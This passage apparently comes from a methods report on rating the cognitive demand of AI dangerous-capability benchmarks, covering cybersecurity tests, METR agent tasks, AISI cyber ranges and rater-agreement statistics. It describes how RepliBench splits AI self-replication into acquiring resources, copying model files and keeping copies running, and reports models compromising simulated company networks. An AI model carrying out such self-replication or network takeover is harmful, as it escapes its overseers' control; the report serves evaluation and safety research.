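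However, "analytical" covers both level 2 and level 3. Some AthenaBench questions describe a software flaw and ask for its severity score, which the solver works out by choosing a value for each of several properties in a published standard. Classifying by given criteria is level 2 work. Other analytical questions in the audit ask which group was behind an attack. These questions are level 3 if the solver has to weigh the evidence in a report, and level 1 if the report describes a famous group's habits and the solver remembers them. AthenaBench could therefore be almost entirely analytical and still contain little level 3 work.

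The four models' labels agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.753, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But models can make the same mistakes, and all four had read the same six worked examples. They were also among the ten models tested in the audit, so Berriche and colleagues treat the labels as an estimate of what the benchmarks cover rather than a reference standard.

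Their audit also includes a case where difficulty had nothing to do with demand. The software released with RedSage-Bench stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which writes out its reasoning before answering, never reached an answer and scored 0%. Without the cutoff, it scored 85.9%. A reader who saw only the first score and the level 1 rating could have concluded that the model was unable to recall basic facts.

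A single statistical factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores across the benchmarks' 23 tasks, so a model that did well on knowledge questions usually did well on analysis questions too. The division between knowledge and analysis could still be meaningful, because the ten models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.4, and such a wide range of ability would probably produce a strong general factor whatever kind of thinking the questions required.

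*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents CSEBenchmark, a test covering 345 topics that a security expert should know. Two practitioners labelled each topic as factual, conceptual or procedural knowledge, and a more experienced colleague settled their disagreements. Web status codes, for example, only need memorising, while the encryption protocol SSL requires an understanding of how it works and the network tool Wireshark requires practice. In total, 121 topics were labelled factual, 136 conceptual and 88 procedural.

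Of the 11,050 multiple-choice questions, 660 are factual, 2,386 are conceptual and 8,004 are procedural. A language model wrote them from source material on each topic, and it wrote more questions for topics with longer material. Procedural topics are therefore 26% of the topics but account for 72% of the questions. A rater who checks the composition of a suite should count items rather than topics, because the items determine the score.

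The three kinds of knowledge don't correspond to Webb's first three levels, because procedural knowledge is often level 1. Webb puts simple, familiar procedures at that level, and a question about which option a command needs tests memory. The results are consistent with this. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, scored 95% on both factual and conceptual questions and 82% on procedural ones. Models generally did well on everyday commands and poorly on specialised tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that the specialised tools appear less often in training data, which in Webb's terms would mean the models had less opportunity to learn about them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest only.

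DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76% on the procedural questions, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, scored 81%. If those questions needed much reasoning, R1 should have had an advantage. The comparison is slightly unfair to R1, though, because the other models received credit for the best of three ways of asking each question, and R1 was asked in only one way.

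A December 2025 test comes closer to covering a full set of levels. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,172 tasks under the six levels of Bloom's revised taxonomy. The table gives results for GPT-5-Mini, the strongest of their five models, and Llama 3.1, the weakest, at the less random of its two settings. The last column gives the probable level under Webb's rules.

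| Bloom level | Tasks | GPT-5-Mini | Llama 3.1 | Likely DOK level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 266 multiple-choice questions, from websites and online courses | 84% and 88% | 74% and 77% | 1 |
| Understand | 39 course questions | 4.51 out of 5 | 4.67 out of 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Apply | 15 course questions | 4.73 out of 5 | 3.93 out of 5 | 2 |
| Analyse | 14 course questions | 4.71 out of 5 | 4.28 out of 5 | 2 or 3 |
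| Evaluate | 26 reports on the threats to a web application | 93 out of 100 | 49 out of 100 | 3 |
| Create | 12 assignments in five course projects | Mean of 8.7 out of 10 per project | Mean of 5.5 out of 10 per project | 2 or 3 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply at the higher levels. Llama's did, but GPT-5-Mini stayed above their strictest reliability threshold at all six levels. The scores are also hard to compare between levels because each level has its own tasks and marking guide.

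A subset of 100 code samples allows a better comparison, because the same samples appear at three levels. Models had to identify the flaw in each sample (Understand), explain how an attacker could use it (Apply) and repair the code (Analyse). When the question stated that the code had a flaw, GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.90, 4.65 and 4.37. When it did not, the averages were 4.08, 4.05 and 4.09, so mentioning the flaw made more difference than the level did. Even these figures are rough, because two markers reached a kappa of only 0.42 on the code samples in an initial check of the grading.

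Bloom's top level, Create, does not correspond to Webb's level 4, which requires extended work. The Create assignments ask for new code and original designs, but the models had to answer in a single reply, and four of the five could write no more than about 3,000 words. An assignment that can be completed in one reply is level 3 at most, however creative it is.

### Practical tasks

For practical tasks, a rater can assume the same kind of solver as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who try its tasks are professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or security. Like new employees, they know the field but not the particular problem. The ratings below assume such a solver.

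In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver must find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. If the weakness is common, a professional recognises it and chooses a suitable tool, which is level 2. If the system behaves in an unfamiliar way, they have to form and test explanations, which is level 3. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses many of these challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that even the institute's expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation.

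A few challenges take long enough that they might be level 4. Digital Today reports one in which the solver had to work out how a finished program operates. AISI estimated that a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, while GPT-5.5 needed 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The rating assumes a human solver, so the model's speed does not lower it. The challenge is level 4 if those 12 hours involve choosing among approaches and connecting many findings, and level 3 if they involve one difficult insight and then a lot of patient work.

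HCAST, a set of 189 tasks from METR, covers a wide range of demand. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the public part of the set, lists human completion times from one minute to seven and a half hours for those tasks. One public task tests reading comprehension on research papers and would be level 1 or 2. Building a basic web server is level 2, because the method is well known but the solver has to make some choices. Making tiny changes to images so that an image classifier makes mistakes is level 3 for a professional who has to work out an approach.

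RE-Bench, also from METR, consists of seven research-engineering problems on which human experts worked for up to eight hours. In one, the solver has to speed up a language-model training program without changing its results. The solver tries an idea, measures the effect and revises the plan, usually many times. This looks like level 4, though a rater who counts a working day as one sitting could choose level 3.

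Neither set requires the solver to specify the problem, which is the first step in Webb's level 4 example of a complete investigation. METR writes tasks that are already well specified, with success criteria that software can check. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, which suggests that omitting this step makes the tasks easier for models.

RepliBench, from AISI, tests whether an agent could copy itself and keep the copy running. It divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's files, starting the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. Most tasks cover one part, and their level depends on how much the instructions reveal. Setting up a program on a rented server from clear instructions is level 1 or 2, while finding a way around an unexpected obstacle is level 3. Doing everything from a single instruction, over days, would be level 4.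 Raters who score each part separately should not use the highest score as the level of self-replication as a whole.

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks of many computers, are the longest tasks considered here. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network with weak defences. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Level 4 is the more likely rating, because the solver does not know the route in advance and has to apply what they learn on one computer to the next. A strict rater might choose level 3, because the designers planted a route for the solver to find.

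### One rating for many steps

A long task contains work at several levels. Suppose an online shop becomes slow every evening, and an engineer has three days to find the cause and fix it. Opening the log files and following the manual to restart a server are level 1. Choosing which measurements to compare and graphing them is level 2. At level 3, the engineer notices that the slowdown coincides with the nightly backup rather than with high customer numbers, and designs a test to confirm it. Moving the backup to the morning then slows down the stock system, so the engineer has to reconsider the plan using what they have learned about the database, the backup and the network.

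The three-day task as a whole requires extended thinking (level 4), which consists of keeping the work coherent over time, although no single step is level 4. Webb's tutorial rates an item by its highest demand, so the task receives a single rating of level 4, which doesn't show how the work divides up.

The loss matters most when a model fails. In AISI's April tests on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Those averages don't show whether the models stopped at a step that needed a new idea or at a routine one. If an agent completes each step with 98% reliability, the errors are independent and it cannot retry, it will finish the range only 52% of the time, so it could fail a level 4 task about half the time without making a mistake in reasoning.

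AISI encountered a version of this problem on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete the range in April, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A single rating for Cooling Tower would have hidden the difference between the office and industrial parts.

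Raters can avoid much of the loss by recording a level for the whole task and a count of its steps at levels 1, 2 and 3. The online shop might then be rated "level 4, with 20 steps at level 1, six at level 2 and three at level 3". An evaluator could compare the count with the point where each attempt ended. This works only if the rater knows the steps in advance, as the designers of The Last Ones did. When a task has no planned route, different solvers may take different steps, and a rater can list them only after someone has succeeded.

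### When does length count?

Webb and METR each have a rule against mistaking a large amount of work for a demanding task. Webb's rule keeps long but repetitive work out of level 4. Under METR's rule for task length, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the problems and work in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

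The rules agree in most cases, but Webb's is based on the thinking the work requires, and METR's on whether someone could split the work up.

| Long piece of work | Webb's scale | METR's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Searching ten million words for one sentence | Level 1, because one simple step repeats | Not a long task, because people could each search a part |
| Solving 1,000 unrelated one-hour maths problems | The level of the hardest problem, normally 3 at most | A one-hour task done 1,000 times |
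| Installing 60 programs from a manual, each of which needs the one before | Level 1, because the manual makes every decision | A long task, because nobody can do the parts separately |
| Debugging a system in which every repair reveals another fault | Level 4 | A long task |

The maths problems show a gap in Webb's rule. He excludes work from level 4 if it is "only repetitive", but each problem may require real reasoning, so the exclusion does not strictly apply. The set still falls short of level 4 because his definition also requires the solver to connect ideas, and there is nothing to connect across separate problems. METR's rule is simpler to apply here.

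The 60 programs show the opposite weakness. METR's rule would seem to count installing them as one long task, even though it requires no decisions. An agent could pass by following instructions accurately for hours. That ability is useful, and probably necessary for self-replication, but it is not extended thinking. A rater who wants to reserve level 4 for demanding work should apply both rules, requiring that the parts depend on one another and that the solver use earlier results to decide what to do next.

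### The ceiling

Even with both rules, many of the agent tasks that matter most for safety fall at level 4. A cyber range that takes a professional 20 hours is far more demanding than Webb's school example of a river study, yet both are rated level 4, as would be a project that took a team of specialists a year.

Results on AISI's ranges show how much can change within level 4. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to solve The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. By mid-May, a newer version had solved it in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models.

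The institute responded with Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger security and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

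Zero Energy was somewhat easier than AISI intended because a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no people were defending the network and some standard protections were off. Zero Energy was still a much harder target than The Last Ones, but both ranges are level 4.

The ranges also seem to require different kinds of thinking, which is what Webb's scale should detect. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems and built their own tools. This is close to Webb's description of a complete investigation. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. The way a model solves a task is only indirect evidence of what the task would demand of a person. But a solver is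 more likely to succeed with known methods when a range has a planted route, and on Zero Energy a solver could not assume that any known method would work.

Applying the definition more strictly would move The Last Ones down to level 3 and separate these two ranges, but it would also put a 20-hour operation across a whole network at the same level as a single capture-the-flag challenge. The problem would also return when AISI builds a range harder than Zero Energy.

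The ceiling also weakens the check on a suite's composition. Suppose a threshold describes level 4 work and a suite consists of three ranges, all at that level. The suite passes Webb's 50% criterion whether the networks are weak or hardened. For some thresholds, this difference is essential. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against "hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. A suite of ranges like The Last Ones would match that threshold's depth-of-knowledge level without testing whether the model can attack hardened targets.

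### Would more levels help?

If the scale had a level 5 for original work, where the solver has to invent a method that nobody has described, raters would have difficulty assigning it in advance. Zero Energy might qualify, but the designers of a range without a planned route do not know what it will take to solve it, and a solver might find a known method that they overlooked. The rating would also go out of date, because a method is original only until someone publishes it. After that, solving the same range could be a matter of choosing the right procedure.

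Evaluators could instead grade level 4 tasks by who could do them. AISI already sorts its shorter challenges into four grades: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. These grades are useful for tracking progress. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. But the grades indicate how much training a person needs, not how much thinking the task requires. A task that depends on one obscure fact would be expert-level in AISI's grades and level 1 on Webb's scale.

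Labels such as Easy and Hard reflect a designer's sense of difficulty, which is an uncertain guide to what will be hard for a model. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, divides its FrontierCyber challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three tiers, doing slightly better as the challenges became supposedly harder. These differences could be due to chance if the tiers are small, but dividing level 4 into Easy and Hard would still bring the designer's uncertain judgment into a scale meant to describe demand.

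Subdividing by the features of the task is more promising, because a rater can check them before anyone attempts it. For cyber ranges, three questions would do much of the work:

- Did the designers plant a route?
- Does the network have strong security controls?
- Does anyone respond while the attempt is under way?

The Last Ones has a planted route, weak controls and no response. Zero Energy has no planted route and strong controls, with automated protection but no people responding. A future range with a live security team would differ from both. For autonomy tasks, the features might be whether the solver has to define the problem and whether mistakes show up immediately or only days later. Another possible feature is human working time, which METR uses for its time-horizon estimates.

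Recording these features next to the level would be better than turning them into levels 5, 6 and 7. They do not form a single order, because a range with a planted route and a live security team could be more or less demanding than Zero Energy. New levels would also break the link with Webb's definitions and with the school research on how consistently people apply them. A description such as "level 4, no planted route, strong controls, no human defenders" keeps that link, and a reader can compare it directly with a threshold about hardened targets.

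## How far do raters agree?

People who rate school tests on Webb's scale disagree about a substantial minority of items. In the most detailed study, teachers on each panel first rated items independently and broadly agreed on 51% to 88% of them, depending on the test. After discussion, they broadly agreed on at least 91%. Raters can disagree about many items and still reach the same conclusion about the whole test. Disagreement matters most when the share of demanding items is close to a cutoff, or when some raters are consistently stricter than others.

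### Percent agreement, kappa and generalizability

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same level. It can be misleading, because two people who use the same few levels will sometimes match by chance. Suppose two raters classify the same 100 items. The first puts 60 at level 1, 20 at level 2 and 20 at level 3, and the second puts 50, 30 and 20 at those levels. If they had assigned the levels at random in these proportions, they would still have matched on about 40 items (30 at level 1, six at level 2 and four at level 3).

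Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. If the two raters match on 70 items, the calculation is:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) uses a common set of labels, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is good and anything higher is very good. On that scale, the kappa for 70% agreement here is only moderate.

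Kappa also depends on the mix of items, which makes it hard to compare across suites. If both raters put 90% of the items at level 1 and the rest at level 2, they would agree on 82% of items by chance. Raters who match on 90% of the items then have a kappa of only 0.44, lower than the first pair, who matched on 70%. A suite made up almost entirely of recall questions could therefore have a low kappa even if its raters rarely disagree, so publishing both kappa and percentage agreement is worthwhile.

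Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 as seriously as one between levels 1 and 4. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more, usually by the square of the distance between the levels. The choice can change the result a great deal. *Agentic Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of a game that teaches financial literacy, reports weighted kappas of 0.90 to 0.93 between pairs of its three experts, but an unweighted Fleiss's kappa of 0.68 for all three together. A kappa of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is.

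Generalizability analysis answers a different question, which is how many raters a panel needs. *Generalizability theory and example* describes it as a descendant of analysis of variance. An analyst first divides the variation in the ratings into real differences between items and differences that come from the raters. The second part includes raters who are strict about everything and raters who read a particular item in an unusual way. The analyst then estimates how reliable the average rating would be with a larger or smaller panel. In a simplified form:

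reliability = item variance / (item variance + rater variance / number of raters)

For example, if the item variance is 0.2 and the rater variance is 0.4, a single rater has a reliability of 0.33. The average of five raters has a reliability of 0.71, and it takes eight raters to reach 0.80. Adding raters reduces only errors that differ from person to person. If the whole panel misunderstands level 3 in the same way, the formula will still give a high reliability.

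The number of items also affects how precisely agreement can be measured. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI models, two experts rated the same 60 items and reached a weighted kappa of 0.40 on one of three qualities. The 95% confidence interval was 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to good. Many dangerous-capability suites have fewer than 60 tasks.

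### What panels of teachers have found

In *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies*, Russell and Moncaleano (2020) followed four panels of teachers who rated twelve Massachusetts state tests. Each panel had seven to nine members and covered three grades in mathematics or English. The teachers used the state's three cognitive levels: identify or recall, infer or analyse, and evaluate or apply. After training, each teacher rated every item alone. If fewer than 70% of the panel chose the same level (fewer than six on a panel of eight), the members discussed the item and could then change their ratings.

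The table gives the share of items that met the 70% threshold before and after discussion, and the number of verdicts about the whole test that changed as a result. These verdicts cover all four of Webb's alignment criteria, including depth-of-knowledge consistency.

| Grade | Maths, before | Maths, after | Maths verdicts changed | English, before | English, after | English verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
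| 3 | 64% | 100% | 2 of 20 | 72% | 100% | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 57% | 91% | 2 of 20 | 88% | 92% | 1 of 16 |
| 5 | 80% | 94% | 1 of 24 | 79% | 100% | 0 of 16 |
| 6 | 65% | 93% | 1 of 20 | 64% | 96% | 0 of 16 |
| 7 | 51% | 92% | 1 of 20 | 64% | 100% | 1 of 16 |
| 8 | 64% | 91% | 1 of 20 | 68% | 96% | 4 of 16 |

The initial figures include agreement by chance, which makes them less impressive. If eight teachers picked levels at random, choosing the middle level 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, at least six would agree on about 32% of the items. The real panels did better, but grade 7 mathematics, at 51%, was not far above that. Agreement also did not rise steadily as the panels moved from one grade to the next, so practice did not help much.

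Discussion brought the ratings together but changed only 15 of the 220 verdicts (7%). On eleven of the tests, no more than 10% changed. The exception was grade 8 English, where two verdicts became stronger and two became weaker. Russell and Moncaleano doubt that discussion is worthwhile if only the verdict matters. An evaluator who wants to report a model's score at each level has more reason to include it, because that requires a reliable rating for every item.

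Agreement after discussion is also weaker evidence than agreement before it, since a confident colleague can persuade a panel of something false. Russell and Moncaleano describe a 2008 study of panels doing the similar work of setting pass marks. Discussion reduced the differences between panel members but did not bring their judgements closer to how test-takers performed. A depth-of-knowledge rating has no such result to check it against, so it is sensible to keep and publish the ratings from before the discussion as well.

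Other studies give more reason for caution. In *Alignment and college admissions*, Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2003) asked University of California faculty and high school teachers to rate a state mathematics exam against what the university expects of new students. (This Webb is Noreen Webb, not Norman Webb, who devised the scale.) The two groups had moderate to strong agreement on each item's topic, and the exam matched its targets well overall.

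Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2007), in *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, analysed 20 raters' judgements of the same exam, including their depth-of-knowledge ratings. The judgements varied considerably, and different subsets of the raters gave different results for how well the exam matched the university's expectations. An earlier report of this work, Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005), *Measurement issues in the alignment of standards and assessments*, adds that the results also depended on how the researchers defined agreement. Most panels are much smaller than 20 people, so some could have reached a different conclusion with different members.

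Norman Webb and two coauthors examined his own method in *Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments* (Webb, Herman and Webb, 2006). They found that agreement among reviewers varied widely, with substantial disagreement about important matters such as which objective an item tests. When they took the disagreement into account, the tests matched the standards less well, and the relative coverage of particular standards changed. They recommended clearer standards, more training and a search for the features of items that leave reviewers uncertain.

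In 1997, Norman Webb advised using at least five reviewers. Lombardi, Seburn and colleagues (2010), in *A generalizability investigation of cognitive demand and rigor ratings*, applied generalizability analysis to ratings of college admissions tests and concluded that five or six raters may be too few. Ratings of mathematics were more dependable than ratings of English, and ratings of cognitive demand were more dependable than ratings of "rigor". The second comparison is encouraging for Webb's scale because it suggests that raters can judge the type of thinking an item requires more consistently than how tough the item is in general.

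People who write test items don't always understand the depth-of-knowledge levels. Wyse and Viger (2011), in *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge*, studied the writers of a Midwestern state's alternate assessments, which are tests for pupils with disabilities who cannot take the standard exam. Many of the writers understood the main features of the scale, but some struggled to explain it or held misconceptions. The writers' ratings were also partly inconsistent with those of separate committees. A developer who rates the items in their own dangerous-capability suite should therefore have someone else rate at least a sample.

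### Why raters disagree

Agreement figures measure how often raters differ, and the reasons are harder to establish. Four causes seem likely from the way the rating works.

Raters may disagree because they have different solvers in mind. The failed PCR run ranged from level 3 for a biology graduate to level 1 for a specialist, so panel members who think of different solvers will rate it differently even if they all apply the rules correctly. A written description of the solver's training, tools and reference material will help in this case, but more discussion of the levels will not.

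Raters who agree on the solver can still imagine different routes to the answer. Suppose a question asks which of the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 solves the equation x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0. A pupil can try each number until one works, which is a simple procedure and level 1. A pupil who ignores the options has to find a way to factorise the expression, which is at least level 2. The panel should rate the least demanding route that earns full marks, because an item only demands what a solver cannot avoid. The equation is therefore level 1. This rule is harder to apply to a cyber range without a planted route, because the raters may not know the least demanding route.

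Verbs can also mislead raters. A rater in a hurry may see "analyse" and choose level 3 without asking what the solver has to analyse. Indirect evidence comes from Bloom's taxonomy, which relies on verbs more than Webb's scale does. Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, had GPT-5 classify exam questions that people had already labelled. On one set, its score for matching the labels rose from 0.79 to 0.84 when the researchers added a list of typical verbs for each level to the examples they gave it. On another set, the list made no difference. The gain suggests that verbs helped predict the labels some people had assigned, though a verb can also be a fair clue to what a question requires.

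Finally, raters may confuse demand with difficulty. Herman and colleagues found in 2003 that depth-of-knowledge ratings were moderately related to item difficulty. Some relationship is normal because complex tasks are often hard, but raters would produce the same pattern if they gave questions higher levels for being obscure. Knowing the results can make this confusion worse. In another study of pass marks that Russell and Moncaleano describe, panel members changed their judgements substantially to fit the performance data they were shown. A rater who has heard that every leading model fails an item may feel pressure to rate it level 3 or 4. The simplest precaution is to finish the ratings before anyone looks at the models' scores.

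### When disagreement changes the verdict

The 12-item test shows why agreement about items and agreement about the verdict can come apart. The standard is at level 3, and the test needs at least half of its items at that level to meet Webb's criterion. Suppose three raters judge which of the items reach level 3:

- Rater A chooses items 1 to 6.
- Rater B chooses items 3 to 8.
- Rater C chooses items 1 to 4.

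Raters A and B each find six demanding items (50%), so the test meets the criterion on their ratings. Rater C finds four (33%), which is below even the "weak" range.

| Pair | Items on which they agree | Kappa | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 of 12 (67%) | 0.33 | Both find that the test meets the criterion |
| A and C | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0.67 | A finds that it does, and C finds that it fails |

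A and B agree on fewer items than A and C do, but their differences cancel out because A rates items 1 and 2 higher and B rates items 7 and 8 higher. C differs from A on only two items but is stricter on both, so those differences do not cancel out. Two raters can therefore reach different verdicts despite a high kappa, or the same verdict despite a low one.

The result also depends on how the panel treats disputed items. If a panel of A and B averages their two shares, the result is 50% and the test passes. If it counts an item as demanding only when both raters do, only items 3 to 6 qualify, so the share falls to 33% and the test fails. Webb and colleagues found that taking disagreement into account can weaken the apparent match between a test and its standard, and this is one way that can happen. Differences that cancel out may also explain why the Massachusetts verdicts were so stable,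 although a verdict will also hold if the test is far from the cutoff.

When a test is close to the cutoff, replacing one rater can change the verdict. Suppose five raters find 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8 demanding items out of 12. Their average is 6.2 items, or 52%, and the test passes. If someone who finds six items replaces the rater who found eight, the average falls to 5.8 items, or 48%, and the verdict becomes "weak". With an average of nine items, replacing one rater would be very unlikely to change the verdict.

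Small groups of items are common even in long tests, because reviewers judge each content area separately. In a Florida Department of Education review of grade 5 mathematics, six reviewers rated 50 items in five areas, an average of ten per area. Depth-of-knowledge consistency was acceptable in four areas and weak in the fifth, measurement. An evaluator who divides a dangerous-capability suite into areas such as planning, acquisition and troubleshooting would face the same problem of small groups.

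Larger suites reduce the effect of random mistakes. A rater might have a 20% chance of putting each item on the wrong side of the line between levels 2 and 3. If half of the items are truly demanding, that rater's estimate of the share of demanding items will typically be off by about 12 percentage points with 12 items, but by less than two points with 600.

However, random mistakes average out only when the true share is near half. If 10% of the items are demanding, the same rater will wrongly promote 20% of the others and wrongly demote 20% of the demanding ones, and so can be expected to rate 26% of all items as demanding. Neither a larger suite nor more raters of the same kind would bring the average back to 10%. Careless rating will therefore make a suite of mostly recall questions look more balanced than it is. A majority vote on each item is better than an average here, provided the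 raters make their mistakes independently.

### Can language models do the rating?

A language model can rate thousands of items cheaply, which would solve the shortage of raters if its ratings were good. The evidence so far is mixed, and it comes from Bloom's taxonomy and other scales used in education.

The closest test to dangerous-capability work involves biology. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, built a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images and wanted to compare its reasoning level with that of other benchmarks. They first tried classifying questions with language models, but the models systematically overestimated the level of thinking involved. A physician-scientist trained in writing medical exam questions then labelled 200 questions by hand, drawn from MicroVQA, two other benchmarks and public question sets. The researchers used these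 labelled questions to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The tuned model placed most questions in comparable research-level and graduate-level benchmarks at Bloom's two lowest levels, and placed more questions from MicroVQA at the third and fourth levels. The result is plausible, since the other benchmarks often ask only what an image shows. But the appendix describing the classifier does not report how often the model agreed with the expert on new questions. With only one expert, agreement between experts could not be measured either. The model may have learned one person's reading of the taxonomy, including any mistakes.

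In a dangerous-capability suite, overestimation of this kind would hide the shortage of demanding items that the rating was meant to reveal.

Models do not always err in that direction. *From Memorization to Creation* (2026) reports that most models recognised questions at Bloom's "Apply" level best and often placed "Analyze" and "Create" questions too low. In *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools tended to place tasks towards the middle of the scale. They gave eleven tools 12 mathematics tasks and a guide with four levels of demand: memorisation, procedures without connections to concepts, procedures with connections, and "doing mathematics", which requires complex thinking without a set method. Experts had placed three tasks at each level.

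The tools chose the right level 62% of the time on average, and DeepSeek, the best of them, reached 83%. They put 77% of their classifications in the two middle levels, although only half of the tasks belonged there. They correctly classified only 27% of the "doing mathematics" tasks. Fox and colleagues found that the tools gave too much weight to surface features, such as the word "procedure" in a task. The tools' explanations often sounded convincing even when the classification was wrong.

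The tools may be capable of better results. They were prompted only to say whether a task had high or low demand, so they may have given less weight to the four levels, and they got the high-or-low question wrong in only six of 133 cases. The tasks were also ones that trainers use to challenge teachers, and most of the tools were free versions. The results suggest that these tools could separate clearly demanding tasks from clearly undemanding ones but could not reliably identify the exact level.

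Better instructions help somewhat. Faraji and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 4,179 questions from five sets that different people had labelled. They used a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 scored 0.71 to 0.76 with no examples, and 0.76 to 0.84 with examples and verbs that experts had chosen for each set. In *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025) got a similar result without examples, with the best language models labelling 72% to 73% of 600 sentences correctly.

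A simple classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained on labelled sentences did much better, with 94% accuracy. But Faraji and colleagues found that classifiers of this kind transfer badly. When they trained two types on one set of questions and tested them on the other sets, scores fell by an average of 0.25 for one type and 0.28 for the other. Part of the drop could come from differences in subject matter. The rest probably comes from differences between labellers, which would mean that the classifiers had learned the habits of particular people. A developer who trained a classifier on one laboratory's biology items could not assume that it would work on another's.

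When several models rate each item, their agreement does not prove that the ratings are good. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), eleven models and three human experts labelled questions that students had asked a chatbot. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did (Fleiss's kappa of 0.53 against 0.47), but the labels they agreed on differed from the ones the experts chose. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

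Comparing a model with the average of several experts can also make the model look better than it is. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so a model may agree with the average more closely than the experts agree with one another. *What Users Cannot See* warns that this does not mean the model has outperformed the experts. A fairer test compares the model with each expert separately, and the experts with each other in the same way.

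Models have had more success with the other half of Webb's method, matching items to standards. In *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025) gave models 12,044 pairs of primary-school questions and skills and asked whether each pair matched. Three-quarters of the pairs were deliberate mismatches. GPT-4o-mini had F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the grade and subject. A program that called every pair a mismatch would score 0.86, so these scores are less impressive than they sound, but the model could clearly tell matches from mismatches. In kindergarten mathematics, for example, it recognised 90% of the true matches and 77% of the mismatches.

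In a separate test, the model had to pick the right skill from a full list, and it did worse in reading, where the skills overlap more. A program that ranked the skills by similarity of meaning placed the right one in its top five more than 95% of the time. This suggests that software could produce a shortlist and people could make the final choice. Such a shortlist could help an evaluator find the part of a threshold that an item addresses. The results are little evidence of whether a model can judge the item's level, since a recall question and a reasoning question can address the same skill.

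Several of these studies used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, and current ones may rate more accurately. Whichever model is used, several people should independently rate a random sample of the items without seeing the model's ratings, and the evaluator should publish how far the model agreed with each person. If the model's errors mostly go in one direction, the evaluator can also correct the estimated overall share of demanding items.

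### Raters for hazardous items

No published study appears to have measured rater agreement on hazardous biology or cyber items, so any problems specific to them must be inferred from other fields. The first problem is finding enough qualified raters. Burgess and colleagues write that "the pool of capable experts is small" for difficult questions about ordinary microscopy. It is presumably smaller for virology or attacks on industrial equipment, particularly if raters also need permission to see the items.

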